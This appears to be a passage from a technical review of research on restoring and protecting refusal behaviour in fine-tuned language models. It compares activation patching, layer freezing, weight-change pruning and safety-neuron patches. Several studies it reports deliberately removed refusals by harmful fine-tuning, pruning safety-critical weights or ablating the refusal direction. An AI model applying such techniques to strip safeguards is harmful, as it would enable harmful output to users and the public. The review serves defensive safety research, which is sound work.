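Sarvam's gap was there when the model shipped. When a model loses refusals through later changes, an engineer can compare it with the original and try to restore what is missing. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, tried this with a single direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They damaged each model in three ways: supervised training on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and deletion of the refusal direction from the weights. All the damaged models complied with nearly every harmful request.

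For the repair, they ran the damaged and original models on the same prompt. Let $v$ be the original model's refusal direction, and let $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{dam}}$ be the coordinates of the two models' states along it. The patched state is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{dam}} + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{orig}} - \alpha_{\text{dam}})\,v.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the patch restores the original coordinate and leaves the rest of the damaged state unchanged. Kabir and Tiganj varied both the layer and $\lambda$, used random directions as controls, and compared the best result for each kind of damage. In both model families, the patch worked well after deletion, partly after reinforcement learning, and hardly at all after supervised training.

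The patch is almost guaranteed to work after deletion, since it puts back exactly what the edit removed. Its success there mainly shows that it works when only one direction is missing. The main comparison keeps only the best layer for each model, so it shows how much the kind of damage matters but not how much the choice of layer does.

The supervised training also harmed the models' general abilities far more than reinforcement learning did. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.6% to 0.7% after supervised training, but only to 81.5% after reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate a hundred times higher for the supervised training, so the repair may have failed more because those models were badly damaged than because their training was supervised. The engineer's Alpaca model was also trained with supervision, but on harmless data and with a small adapter, so it needn't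 be as hard to repair.

Kabir and Tiganj found an effective remedy that did not require knowing where refusal is located. They told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), this lowered the average score of the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning from 4.99 to 1.53, and that of its Llama counterpart from 4.98 to 2.56. The same instruction changed the scores of the models given supervised training by at most 0.25. The models trained by reinforcement learning could also still judge requests as harmful when asked. If the Alpaca model does recognize harm, a prompt like this would be easy to try before any edit and would provide a baseline for judging the edit.

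### How much of the state a repair has to restore

Lee and colleagues compared a single direction with the complete state at several depths. Supervised training on up to 100 harmful examples had removed nearly all refusals from their models. They ran each damaged model alongside its original and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's state with the original's for the prompt and every token of the answer.

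In one set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the state at layer 12 restored refusals on at most 5% of harmful prompts. Replacing it at layer 15 restored them on 77% to 91%, and from layer 18 onwards the model refused about as often as the original. The layer where this sharp change occurred depended on the amount of damage, so it does not mark a fixed location for refusal. In a separate set of runs, the change came at about layer 12 after training on 5 harmful examples and about layer 17 after 100.

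Replacing the complete state supplies everything the original model has computed up to that layer, so an engineer can't learn from it what a smaller repair would have to contain. Lee and colleagues therefore divided the missing information in two. They collected the differences between the original and damaged states in a matrix $D$ and found the direction $u_1$ that accounts for most of the variation in it. They then restored either the part of $D$ along $u_1$, which is $u_1 u_1^{\top} D$, or only the remainder. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of 40 harmful prompts refused after each repair.

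| Damaged model | Layer | Complete state | Main direction only | Everything else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, attention weights trained | 22 of 32 | 93 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama, attention and MLP weights trained | 18 of 32 | 90 | 35 | 28 |
| Llama, attention and MLP weights trained | 26 of 32 | 95 | 3 | 68 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 85 | 17 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 17 of 40 | 93 | 82 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 22 of 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

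In OLMo, restoring one direction was enough. In the first Llama model, neither the main direction nor the remainder did much alone, but together they restored nearly every refusal, like the AND gate described earlier. In the second Llama model, the main direction became less useful between layers 18 and 26, while the remainder became more useful. Patching the complete state would succeed in all six rows, so an engineer couldn't tell from that success whether to restore one direction or many.

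The main direction of the difference isn't necessarily the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues also tried writing the original refusal direction back, over several bands of layers and at several strengths. The best attempt on Llama reached 37% refusal, compared with 92% in the original. One attempt on Qwen2.5-14B reached 98%, close to the original's 99%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original refused none. Its selectivity score $\Delta$ was 32 points, compared with 99 for the original.

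### Pasting the output of 17 attention heads

A repair can also restore a set of components instead of one direction or a whole layer. An exploratory experiment posted on a web forum in 2026 did this for unsafe medical advice rather than refusal. The experimenter used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad advice, and divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks.

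The search copied outputs from the original model into the damaged one while both ran on the same question. It first tested promising units one at a time, then added them to a set one by one, keeping each only if the answers improved and accuracy on science questions held up. The final set contained 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model then rated the answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which repair had produced each answer.

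| Model or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Damaged model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Paste the output of 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Put three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Remove a single direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruct the model to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The 17 heads clearly did better than the single direction. In a multiple-choice test, they moved the model towards safe answers much more than 17 random units did. But the experimenter left the random units out of the comparison of written answers, and used one training run and a small set of questions. A similar search in Llama-3.1-8B raised safe answers from 3 to 19 of 30, compared with 24 for the original, but only after the experimenter loosened a limit on side effects that had stopped the search too early.

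According to the post, the harmful training had changed only the output matrices of MLP blocks, so the 17 heads had the same weights in both models, and copying those weights across would have done nothing. Pasting the heads' outputs worked because, in the original model, those outputs reflected undamaged computation earlier in the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the heads were damaged. The units that training had changed most were also not the ones whose outputs mattered most, with a rank correlation of −0.17 between how much a unit changed and how much its output mattered.

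Restoring the weights of the 17 heads would therefore repair the wrong thing. Making the paste permanent would require training those heads to produce good outputs from damaged inputs, or repairing the MLP weights. Without one of these changes, the paste requires running both models for every answer.

### Why the strongest contributor may be a poor handle

Attribution narrowed the search in Sarvam to two of the network's 38 attention and MLP blocks, both in the last layer. Weakening one of them, the attention block, was the best of the repairs whose side effects were measured. But attribution didn't show that this would have smaller side effects than amplifying the experts, so the experimenters had to try both.

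*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a different problem, in which language models give mathematical answers with the wrong sign. Several layers write the sign along a shared direction, and the layers an intervention misses compensate for those it changes. Subtracting a layer's contribution works when the layer adds the same sign regardless of the input, but layers that amplify a sign set by earlier layers are hard to correct this way. A map of each layer's contribution could give both kinds the same score.

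The distinction could matter for the engineer's Llama as well. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, resetting later MLP blocks in this model removed 64% of the shift that began in early attention blocks, while resetting attention in the same later layers removed 49%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the blocks affect one another. These results make later MLP blocks a sensible place to look, but if those blocks mostly amplify a signal from earlier layers, strengthening them won't help with requests where the signal never reaches them.

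A smaller site isn't always better. Editing one changes fewer weights, but it can leave out something refusal depends on. In Sarvam, halving a whole attention block recovered refusals, while editing its most suspect heads showed no benefit. In the medical experiment, 17 heads did better than one direction, and in Lee and colleagues' Llama models, a complete state did better than any part of it.

For the Alpaca model, the engineer could use attribution to shortlist late blocks, including any that oppose refusal, then try weakening or strengthening each by the same proportion. The list should also include blocks with low attribution scores as controls. Counting completed answers, and doing so in every language the customer uses, would avoid the two gaps that make Sarvam's cost table hard to interpret.

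## Freezing the located layers to protect refusal

If the engineer finds a repair that works, the next customer will probably fine-tune the model again. The fourth premise is that a change made at the located site will last. The most direct way to protect it is to freeze the weights that refusal depends on, so that training updates only the rest of the model. If refusal really depends on those weights, we might expect it to survive. Four studies have tried this, and their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in their training data.

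### Three tests with ordinary data

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the smallest set of weights that Llama 2 chat models need in order to refuse. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they estimated how much the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on an example $x$ would change if that weight were zero:

$$I(W_{ij}, x) = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|.$$

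They averaged this score over refusals of harmful requests, then separately over answers to ordinary instructions, and selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Setting these weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, made Llama-2-7B-chat answer nearly every harmful prompt, while its average accuracy on seven standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When they instead removed the weights that ranked highest for refusals, including those that also ranked high for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%.

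They then froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, the same harmless dataset that damaged the engineer's model. With nothing frozen, the model answered 53%, 91% and 94% of harmful prompts, respectively. Freezing about 10% of all weights, more than three times the share that was enough to destroy refusal, made almost no difference. Freezing 67% lowered the figures to 23%, 85% and 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

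*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much better result from freezing whole layers. The researchers found a short run of middle layers that helps the model tell malicious requests from normal ones. They located it by comparing the vectors that enter each layer, scaling the weights of candidate layers and measuring the effect on over-refusal. Fine-tuning with these "safety layers" frozen preserved much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning did. The training data was either ordinary instructions or data with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The researchers didn't test the freeze against plain pairs of harmful requests and answers.

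Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, froze neurons and input channels instead. They removed units from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find which ones mattered only for safety, only for other abilities, for both, or for neither. About 1.3% of units in Llama 2 and 1.4% in Llama 3 mattered only for safety. They then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and on Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions. In one version they froze the safety-only units and the most important shared ones, about 7.5% of the model. In the other they froze the safety-only units and every shared unit, about 72% of Llama 2.

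The table shows the percentage of prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, that each model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | About 7.5% frozen | All safety-only and shared units frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.2 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 1.5 | 14.2 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
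| Llama 3, Dolly | 1.5 | 61.2 | 51.4 | 40.6 |

Freezing helped in every row, but the Llama 3 model trained on Dolly still answered half of the harmful prompts with 7.5% of its units frozen. Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers in their Llama 3 experiments to save compute. The conference version of *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that freezing lets a model "retain its safety attributes", which is generous for the Llama 3 results.

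Li and Kim considered whether any restriction on training would have protected the model equally well. Adapters such as LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, so training fewer weights isn't enough. A matched control would have frozen the same number of randomly chosen units.

Two of these studies have conflicting results even though both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and counted refusal phrases on AdvBench prompts. With nothing frozen, the model answered 94% of the prompts in one study and 5.3% in Li and Kim's. The training settings must have differed a great deal, and Li and Kim had far less damage to prevent by freezing layers.

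### What survives harmful training

Lee and colleagues tested freezing under harsher conditions, using six chat models from four families and the same training on harmful examples as in their experiments on restoring complete states.

The researchers trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the damaged ones to check whether those models still represented harm. In models damaged with 100 harmful examples, the probes scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts did so about 84% of the time, and the probes beat it in 67 of 72 tests.

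The probes' original cut-offs worked much less well. In 49 of the 72 tests, accuracy was 60% or lower, where guessing would give 50%. Some probes labelled nearly every prompt harmless even though the harmful ones still scored higher. Lee and colleagues could partly correct this by choosing a new cut-off from harmless prompts alone. On new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 60% to 71%, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. Moving the cut-off doesn't make the model refuse, though a company could perhaps use such a probe to flag harmful requests.

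Lee and colleagues chose which layers to freeze by restoring states. They defined the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer where pasting in the original model's state brought back at least half as many refusals as pasting it in at the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples, this is the sharp change described earlier, at layer 15 or 17 depending on the experiment. (Layers count from zero.)

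Pasting in any unfamiliar state might have disrupted the harmful answer and produced a refusal by accident. To test this, the researchers also pasted in the original model's states from different prompts. At layers 18 and 23 of Llama, states from the same prompt restored refusals on 90% to 97% of requests, states from another harmful prompt did so on 47% to 57%, and states from a harmless prompt did so on at most 7%. Recovery at these layers therefore depended on both whether the state came from a harmful prompt and whether that prompt matched the request.

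The recovery depth didn't simply reflect where training changed the weights most. On four models, increasing training from 50 to 100 examples moved the bulk of the weight change to deeper layers, but the average recovery depth stayed the same. The recovery depth also didn't match the depth at which the original model last writes its refusal direction, which was deeper than the recovery depth in two models and shallower in the other two.

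### Freezing up to the recovery depth

If restoring the state at layer 15 or 17 brings back refusals, a natural defence is to keep every layer up to that point unchanged. Lee and colleagues repeated the training on 100 harmful examples with all layers up to about that depth frozen. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

The original models refused between 91% and 100% of harmful prompts. With the located layers frozen, they refused at most 3%. The control refused between 0% and 7%, which is no better in practice. The table also gives the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe. All figures are percentages, and ranges cover three training runs.

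| Model | Located layers | Refusals, located layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, control layers frozen |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
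| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Freezing the located layers made the answers less harmful in all six models, though only slightly in Llama. The share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Almost all of these answers were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the Llama model repeated the request and added that such theft was illegal and unethical. A company that cares mainly about harmful output would count this as a partial success, although the model no longer refuses.

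Lee and colleagues also froze the safety layers that *Safety Layers* reports for four models, such as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fully trained the remaining layers, as the original method does, instead of using adapters. Refusal rates fell from at least 93% before training to between 0% and 19% afterward. As a control, they froze an equally wide band higher in the network, which gave similar results on all four models, with slightly more refusals on Llama-2-7B-chat.

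This result shows that freezing the published band of layers offers no particular protection when the training examples directly teach a model to answer harmful requests. It doesn't contradict the earlier success with ordinary and backdoored data.

### Where the damage went

Lee and colleagues then asked how training had removed refusals without changing the located layers. They froze progressively more of Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the harmful training, and measured the recovery depth again.

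| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
| 0–27 | 30 or later in all three |

Freezing layers 0 to 17 was bound to raise the layer at which restoring the original model's state brings back refusals. The damaged and original models have identical states through layer 17, so pasting one into the other there does nothing. Recovery could still have appeared at layer 18, but restoring the state at layers 18, 21 and 24 brought back almost no refusals. Recovery came about ten layers above the frozen part.

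Copying states in the other direction supports this result. When Lee and colleagues took the state at layer 28 from the model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen and pasted it into the original model, refusals fell from at least 93% to zero. Pasting in a state from a harmlessly trained model left refusals at 78% to 85%.

In the unrestricted run, training had also changed the layers above 17, but those changes alone weren't enough to stop refusals once the researchers restored the earlier state. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the upper layers enough to stop refusals on their own. The same thing can happen in the toy model, where freezing A and B preserves the 4 points they add for a harmful prompt, but C can still learn to subtract 3.

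In the other five models, recovery appeared two to nine layers above the frozen part. In Tulu it moved only from layer 15 to layer 17, little more than the minimum shift the freeze forces. The evidence that damage can move far therefore comes mainly from Llama, the only model on which the researchers tried the full series of freezes.

They also trained only four layers at a time, either the first four or the last four. Training the first four reduced refusals to between 0% and 32% in all six models. The later layers kept their original weights but received altered input. Training the last four was nearly as damaging in five of the models, while OLMo-2-13B kept 57% to 69% of its refusals. Freezing a middle band of layers, however accurately chosen, therefore still allows training to damage refusal through the layers before or after it.

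Freezing every layer but the last did protect refusal in the two OLMo models. OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73% of harmful prompts and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96%. The other four models refused at most 13%, so even this restriction isn't reliable, and it leaves a customer very little of the model to train.

### When freezing works

The located layers did matter when there were only a few harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused after the smaller amounts of training.

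| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Control layers frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

In Llama, freezing the located layers preserved almost every refusal after training on five harmful examples, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end preserved few. The located layers were therefore the ones that a small amount of harmful training had to change to remove refusals. This protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. In Yi, freezing layers at the other end worked nearly as well, so position mattered little. Freezing couldn't be assessed in OLMo-2-13B because so few examples didn't remove its refusals even when no layers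 were frozen.

Harmful examples are more likely to reach a company by accident, mixed into a customer's data. Lee and colleagues imitated this by training Llama on 100 examples, five of them harmful. After training, the model refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts with the located layers frozen, compared with 0% to 10% with nothing frozen and 2% to 6% for the control. Freezing the located layers also preserved most of the improvement on the customer's task, measured by how well the model predicted reference answers. When 15 of the 100 examples were harmful, the model with those layers frozen refused only 8% to 14% of harmful prompts.

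Freezing may not protect refusal at 5% contamination in larger datasets. The mixed data had the same number of harmful examples as the smallest test with purely harmful data, and the two gave similar results. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a customer with 10,000 examples and 5% contamination would supply 500 harmful ones, far more than the number at which the protection failed.

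The four studies probably disagree more because of how strongly their training pushed against refusal than because of which parts of the network they froze. Freezing seems to block the easiest way for training to remove refusals, but not the other ways that stronger training can remove them. The 2024 result fits this pattern, even though that study trained on harmless data. Freezing 67% of the weights more than halved the number of harmful prompts the model answered after training on ten Alpaca examples, but made little difference after 50.

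The engineer could rerun the customer's Alpaca training with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and again with layers 14 to 31 frozen as a control. But the customer used 1,600 examples, so success with five harmful ones gives little idea of what to expect. Freezing also can't repair a model that training has already damaged.

### Removing the largest parts of the weight change

Lee and colleagues tested another repair that an engineer can apply afterwards. It looks for the damage within the weight change itself, without choosing any layers. An adapter of rank 16 changes each matrix by a sum of at most 16 simple patterns,

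$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{16},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unit vectors and $\sigma_i$ is the size of pattern $i$. The repair deletes the two largest patterns from every matrix that the adapter changed and keeps the other 14.

After short harmful training that changed only the attention weights, deleting the two largest patterns in the weight change brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% in Llama, Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen. It didn't increase over-refusal in the tests that measured it. Deleting two random patterns never raised refusals above 26%, but this isn't a fully matched control, because the two largest patterns made up about two thirds of the weight change (by squared size) in similar Llama runs.

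Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair in Llama. The repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate in the favourable case, but 74% when the adapter also changed the MLP weights, and only 35% when that wider training ran for eight passes through the data instead of three. An adversary who anticipates the repair can defeat it completely.

Lee and colleagues built a warning score from the way the weight change was spread across its patterns and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes. The score missed 11 of 14 failures, ten of them after ordinary harmful training. An engineer would therefore have to count refusals after the repair to tell whether it had failed.

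In another experiment, the researchers kept only the part of the weight change that lay along directions in which the original post-training had altered the model. This left 8% to 17% of the change by size and restored refusals to between 80% and 96% after ordinary harmful training. As a baseline, they shrank the whole change to the same size without selecting directions, which restored refusals to between 28% and 78%. Choosing the directions helped, but a good part of the recovery came from undoing most of the training.

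Undoing the training can also reduce the customer's gains, by an amount that depends on how they are measured. In nine Llama runs on mostly harmless data, the researchers deleted the fewest patterns that restored at least 80% of the original refusal rate. The models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in writing answers that overlapped with the references.

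The Alpaca adapter changed only attention weights, which was the favourable case. In three runs on entirely harmless data, deleting only the largest pattern met the same standard, though those models may not have lost many refusals. The engineer could delete one pattern, then two, then four, comparing the model's refusals and its written answers on the customer's task after each step with those from an adapter shrunk by the same amount.

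## Safety patches confined to chosen modules

Four safety patching methods published in 2025 and 2026 each include a way to choose which small part of the network to change. Each made models refuse more or answer less harmfully. The four teams only partly compared their chosen sites with others, so these gains don't show that localization chose a good site.

### Strengthening a circuit of MLP weights

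C-ΔΘ, a method Kasliwal and colleagues published in February 2026, makes a model refuse more requests in one category of harm, such as crime. It uses pairs of prompts on the same topic to estimate how much each channel (a slice of an MLP block's second weight matrix) affects whether an answer begins like a refusal. The model should refuse only one prompt in each pair.

The researchers then train two copies of the model, changing only the highest-ranked channels. One copy learns to refuse harmful prompts, which gives weights $\theta^+$, and the other learns to answer them, which gives $\theta^-$. The patch adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

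$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

Taking the difference should cancel whatever both copies learned, such as the style of the training prompts, and keep what distinguishes refusing from answering.

The method selects the same fraction of channels in every layer, so its results can't show whether layer 10 is a better place to patch than layer 25. Because it ranks channels by the absolute size of their effect, it can also select channels that oppose refusal.

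The table shows refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the engineer's original model, with refusals of harmless prompts in brackets. The last column gives the rates for an existing method that makes a similar edit to the whole network.

| Category | Original model, % | Selected channels edited, % | Whole network edited, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crime | 42.2 (1.2) | 75.0 (1.4) | 74.2 (18.0) |
| Hate | 61.8 (1.4) | 68.6 (1.4) | 66.6 (8.2) |
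| Health | 12.2 (1.2) | 35.8 (5.0) | 45.8 (18.0) |
| Legal | 4.4 (1.2) | 28.2 (3.4) | 29.0 (4.8) |
| Sexual content | 8.4 (1.2) | 52.0 (2.6) | 41.6 (5.8) |

The restricted edit caused less over-refusal in every category. Across all six Llama and Gemma models tested, over-refusal ranged from 1.0% to 10.6%. Kasliwal and colleagues measured the effect on ability in two smaller models. The crime edit lowered Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score by 6.0 points, but no other edit lowered either model's score by more than 2.2 points.

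As a control, the researchers edited the lowest-ranked channels instead. The next table gives the selectivity score $\Delta$ (refusal minus over-refusal), calculated from their results.

| Category | Gemma-3-4B, highest-ranked | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, highest-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, lowest-ranked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crime | 87.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Hate | 85.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 57.8 |
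| Health | 46.2 | 46.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 |
| Legal | 21.6 | 44.4 | 23.0 | 7.4 |
| Sexual content | 89.2 | 69.2 | 45.8 | 11.8 |

In Llama, editing the highest-ranked channels worked better in all five categories, but in Gemma it was clearly better only for crime and sexual content. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that editing the wrong channels ruins the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Some of the Gemma results fit this conclusion, such as the health edit, which made the model refuse 36.4% of harmless prompts. But the hate edit worked well even in the Gemma channels that attribution ranked lowest. After it, the model refused 89.2% of harmful prompts and only 1.6% of harmless ones.

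The control edits may also have been too strong, since several in Gemma far exceeded the team's limits on over-refusal. A weaker edit to the same channels might have been more selective. Random channels would also be a more neutral control, since the lowest-ranked ones may be unusual in other ways.

On SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests, every edit to these two models raised overall refusal. The edits also affected categories they weren't meant to change. In Gemma, the sexual-content edit raised refusal of legal requests from 20% to 95%, compared with 90% for the legal edit, while the hate edit lowered refusal of crime requests from 75.6% to 69.4%. The edits probably change parts of the network that several categories share, so an engineer who patches one category should test the others too.

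### Transplanting and training safety neurons

In 2025, Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, restored safety by copying weights from a safer model. They had put all of their model's safety training into a LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B, and later fine-tuning changed the same adapter. Their donor was an exaggerated version of the safety-trained adapter. If $W_0$ is the adapter after supervised training and $W_a$ the adapter after further safety training, the donor is

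$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0),$$

with $\beta = 0.9$. This continues almost as far again in the direction of the last stage of safety training.

The method then finds the safety-critical neurons, which are the about 20% of positions in the adapter's matrices that contribute most to safe answers. It compares their values in the donor and the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. The layers that differ most are the most likely to receive the donor's values.

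Yi and colleagues trained the model to judge whether film reviews were positive, using 1,000 examples, 5% of which they had replaced with harmful ones. The repair cut the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer from 56.6% to 20.4% without lowering accuracy on the film reviews. Copying randomly selected neurons cut the unsafe share only to 46.1%, while three other selection methods cut it to 30.1–31.4%.

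The choice of neurons mattered, although copying random ones produced more than a quarter of the improvement. The control copied the same number of neurons but probably changed the weights less, because the method picks positions with large values.

The choice of donor also mattered a lot. On a news-sorting task, the repaired model gave unsafe answers to 44.4% of harmful prompts with an ordinary safety-trained donor and 29.9% with the exaggerated one. When the original safety training used only supervised examples, the repair barely helped, lowering unsafe answers from 53.3% to 46.6%. Yi and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, a serious gap when the donor is an exaggerated version of a safety-trained model. The engineer also couldn't use this method directly, because Meta didn't release Llama's safety training as a separate adapter.

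In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal, trained the neurons they found instead of copying them. They define a neuron as any row or column of a weight matrix, and call it a safety neuron if removing it noticeably changes the model's internal state on every harmful prompt in a test set. The search doesn't compare these results with harmless prompts, so it can also pick up neurons that the model needs for any text.

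Switching off these safety neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it to only 21.9%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention blocks, and the early layers mattered most. An engineer who followed these findings would edit mainly attention blocks, whereas Zong and colleagues' transplants worked best with MLP weights.

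SN-Tune is a patch that trains only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. It reduced the share of direct harmful requests that the models answered, from 30% to 0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 36% to 0% in Mistral-7B and from 92% to 0% in Vicuna-13B. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed the same or rose slightly. However, the main results don't include over-refusal, and the paper compares safety neurons with random ones only when switching them off, not when training them. So training a random 0.5% of neurons on the same 50 refusals might have worked just as well.

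Training the neurons for too long can also ruin the model. In one of the team's tests on the base model Llama-2-7B, ten passes through the training data reduced both the harmfulness score and the ability score to zero.

SN-Tune's effect didn't last well under further training. When Zhao and colleagues trained patched and unpatched versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, the patched model answered 38% of harmful prompts and the unpatched one 41%. The team then patched only the safety neurons that the model doesn't also use for ordinary text, which lowered the figure to 26%. In Mistral, the same restriction lowered it from 72% to 41%. This is a good argument for using a map to decide which weights to avoid, because later training is likely to change the weights used for ordinary text. But some of the benefit might come from changing fewer neurons, and patching a random subset of the same size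 could test this.

### Writing the refusal direction back into the weights

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) presented a patch called SPECTRA. Of the four methods, it fits the engineer's problem best because it uses the original chat model's refusal direction to repair models that companies or researchers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. It needs no training.

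The patch changes the matrices through which one layer's attention and MLP blocks write to the residual stream. Let $W$ be such a matrix and $r$ the original model's refusal direction, with length 1. The researchers run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the directions in which $W$'s output varies most. If $\Pi$ keeps the part of an output that lies along those directions and discards the rest, the new matrix is

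$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W.$$

For an output $h = Wx$, this gives

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r.$$

Suppose a block's output, after $\Pi$, has a coordinate of 3 along $r$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the patch adds 0.3. If the coordinate is 0, the patch adds nothing, and if it is −3, the patch subtracts 0.3, which moves the output further from refusal. Because the patch amplifies a signal the block already writes, it can affect harmful prompts more than harmless ones. It would probably do little for a request like the one about scraping email addresses, which had almost no refusal signal left after Alpaca training.

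In the Llama 2 models, the projection keeps about half to three quarters of the 4,096 possible directions, so it is less narrow than the researchers' term "low-rank" suggests.

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered before and after the patch. The domain-specific prompts are about the subject of the fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned model | General prompts, before | General prompts, after | Domain-specific prompts, before | Domain-specific prompts, after |
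|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 | 0 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 | 0 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

Only the Gemma finance model had lost many refusals of ordinary harmful requests, so only that model could improve much on them. The domain-specific results are more informative, although the Llama finance model improved by just two prompts out of 142. SPECTRA also made most of the models more resistant to deliberate attacks.

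The refusal rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. That is encouraging, but a harder test for a medical model would use harmless questions about overdoses or poisons. The largest loss of ability was 5 points on a reading test, again in the Gemma finance model.

Chhabra and colleagues chose the layer by searching the fine-tuned model for its own best refusal direction. In the Llama medical model this was layer 13, while the original direction came from layer 14. They compared the two layers using a simpler version of the patch without $\Pi$. Under one kind of attack, the unpatched model answered 31% of harmful prompts, the model patched at layer 14 answered 20%, and the one patched at layer 13 answered 4%. Under another, the two patched models answered nearly the same share, 11.6% and 10.8%. Comparing two neighbouring layers in one model can't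 establish whether layer 13 is the best site, or whether a randomly chosen layer would do nearly as well.

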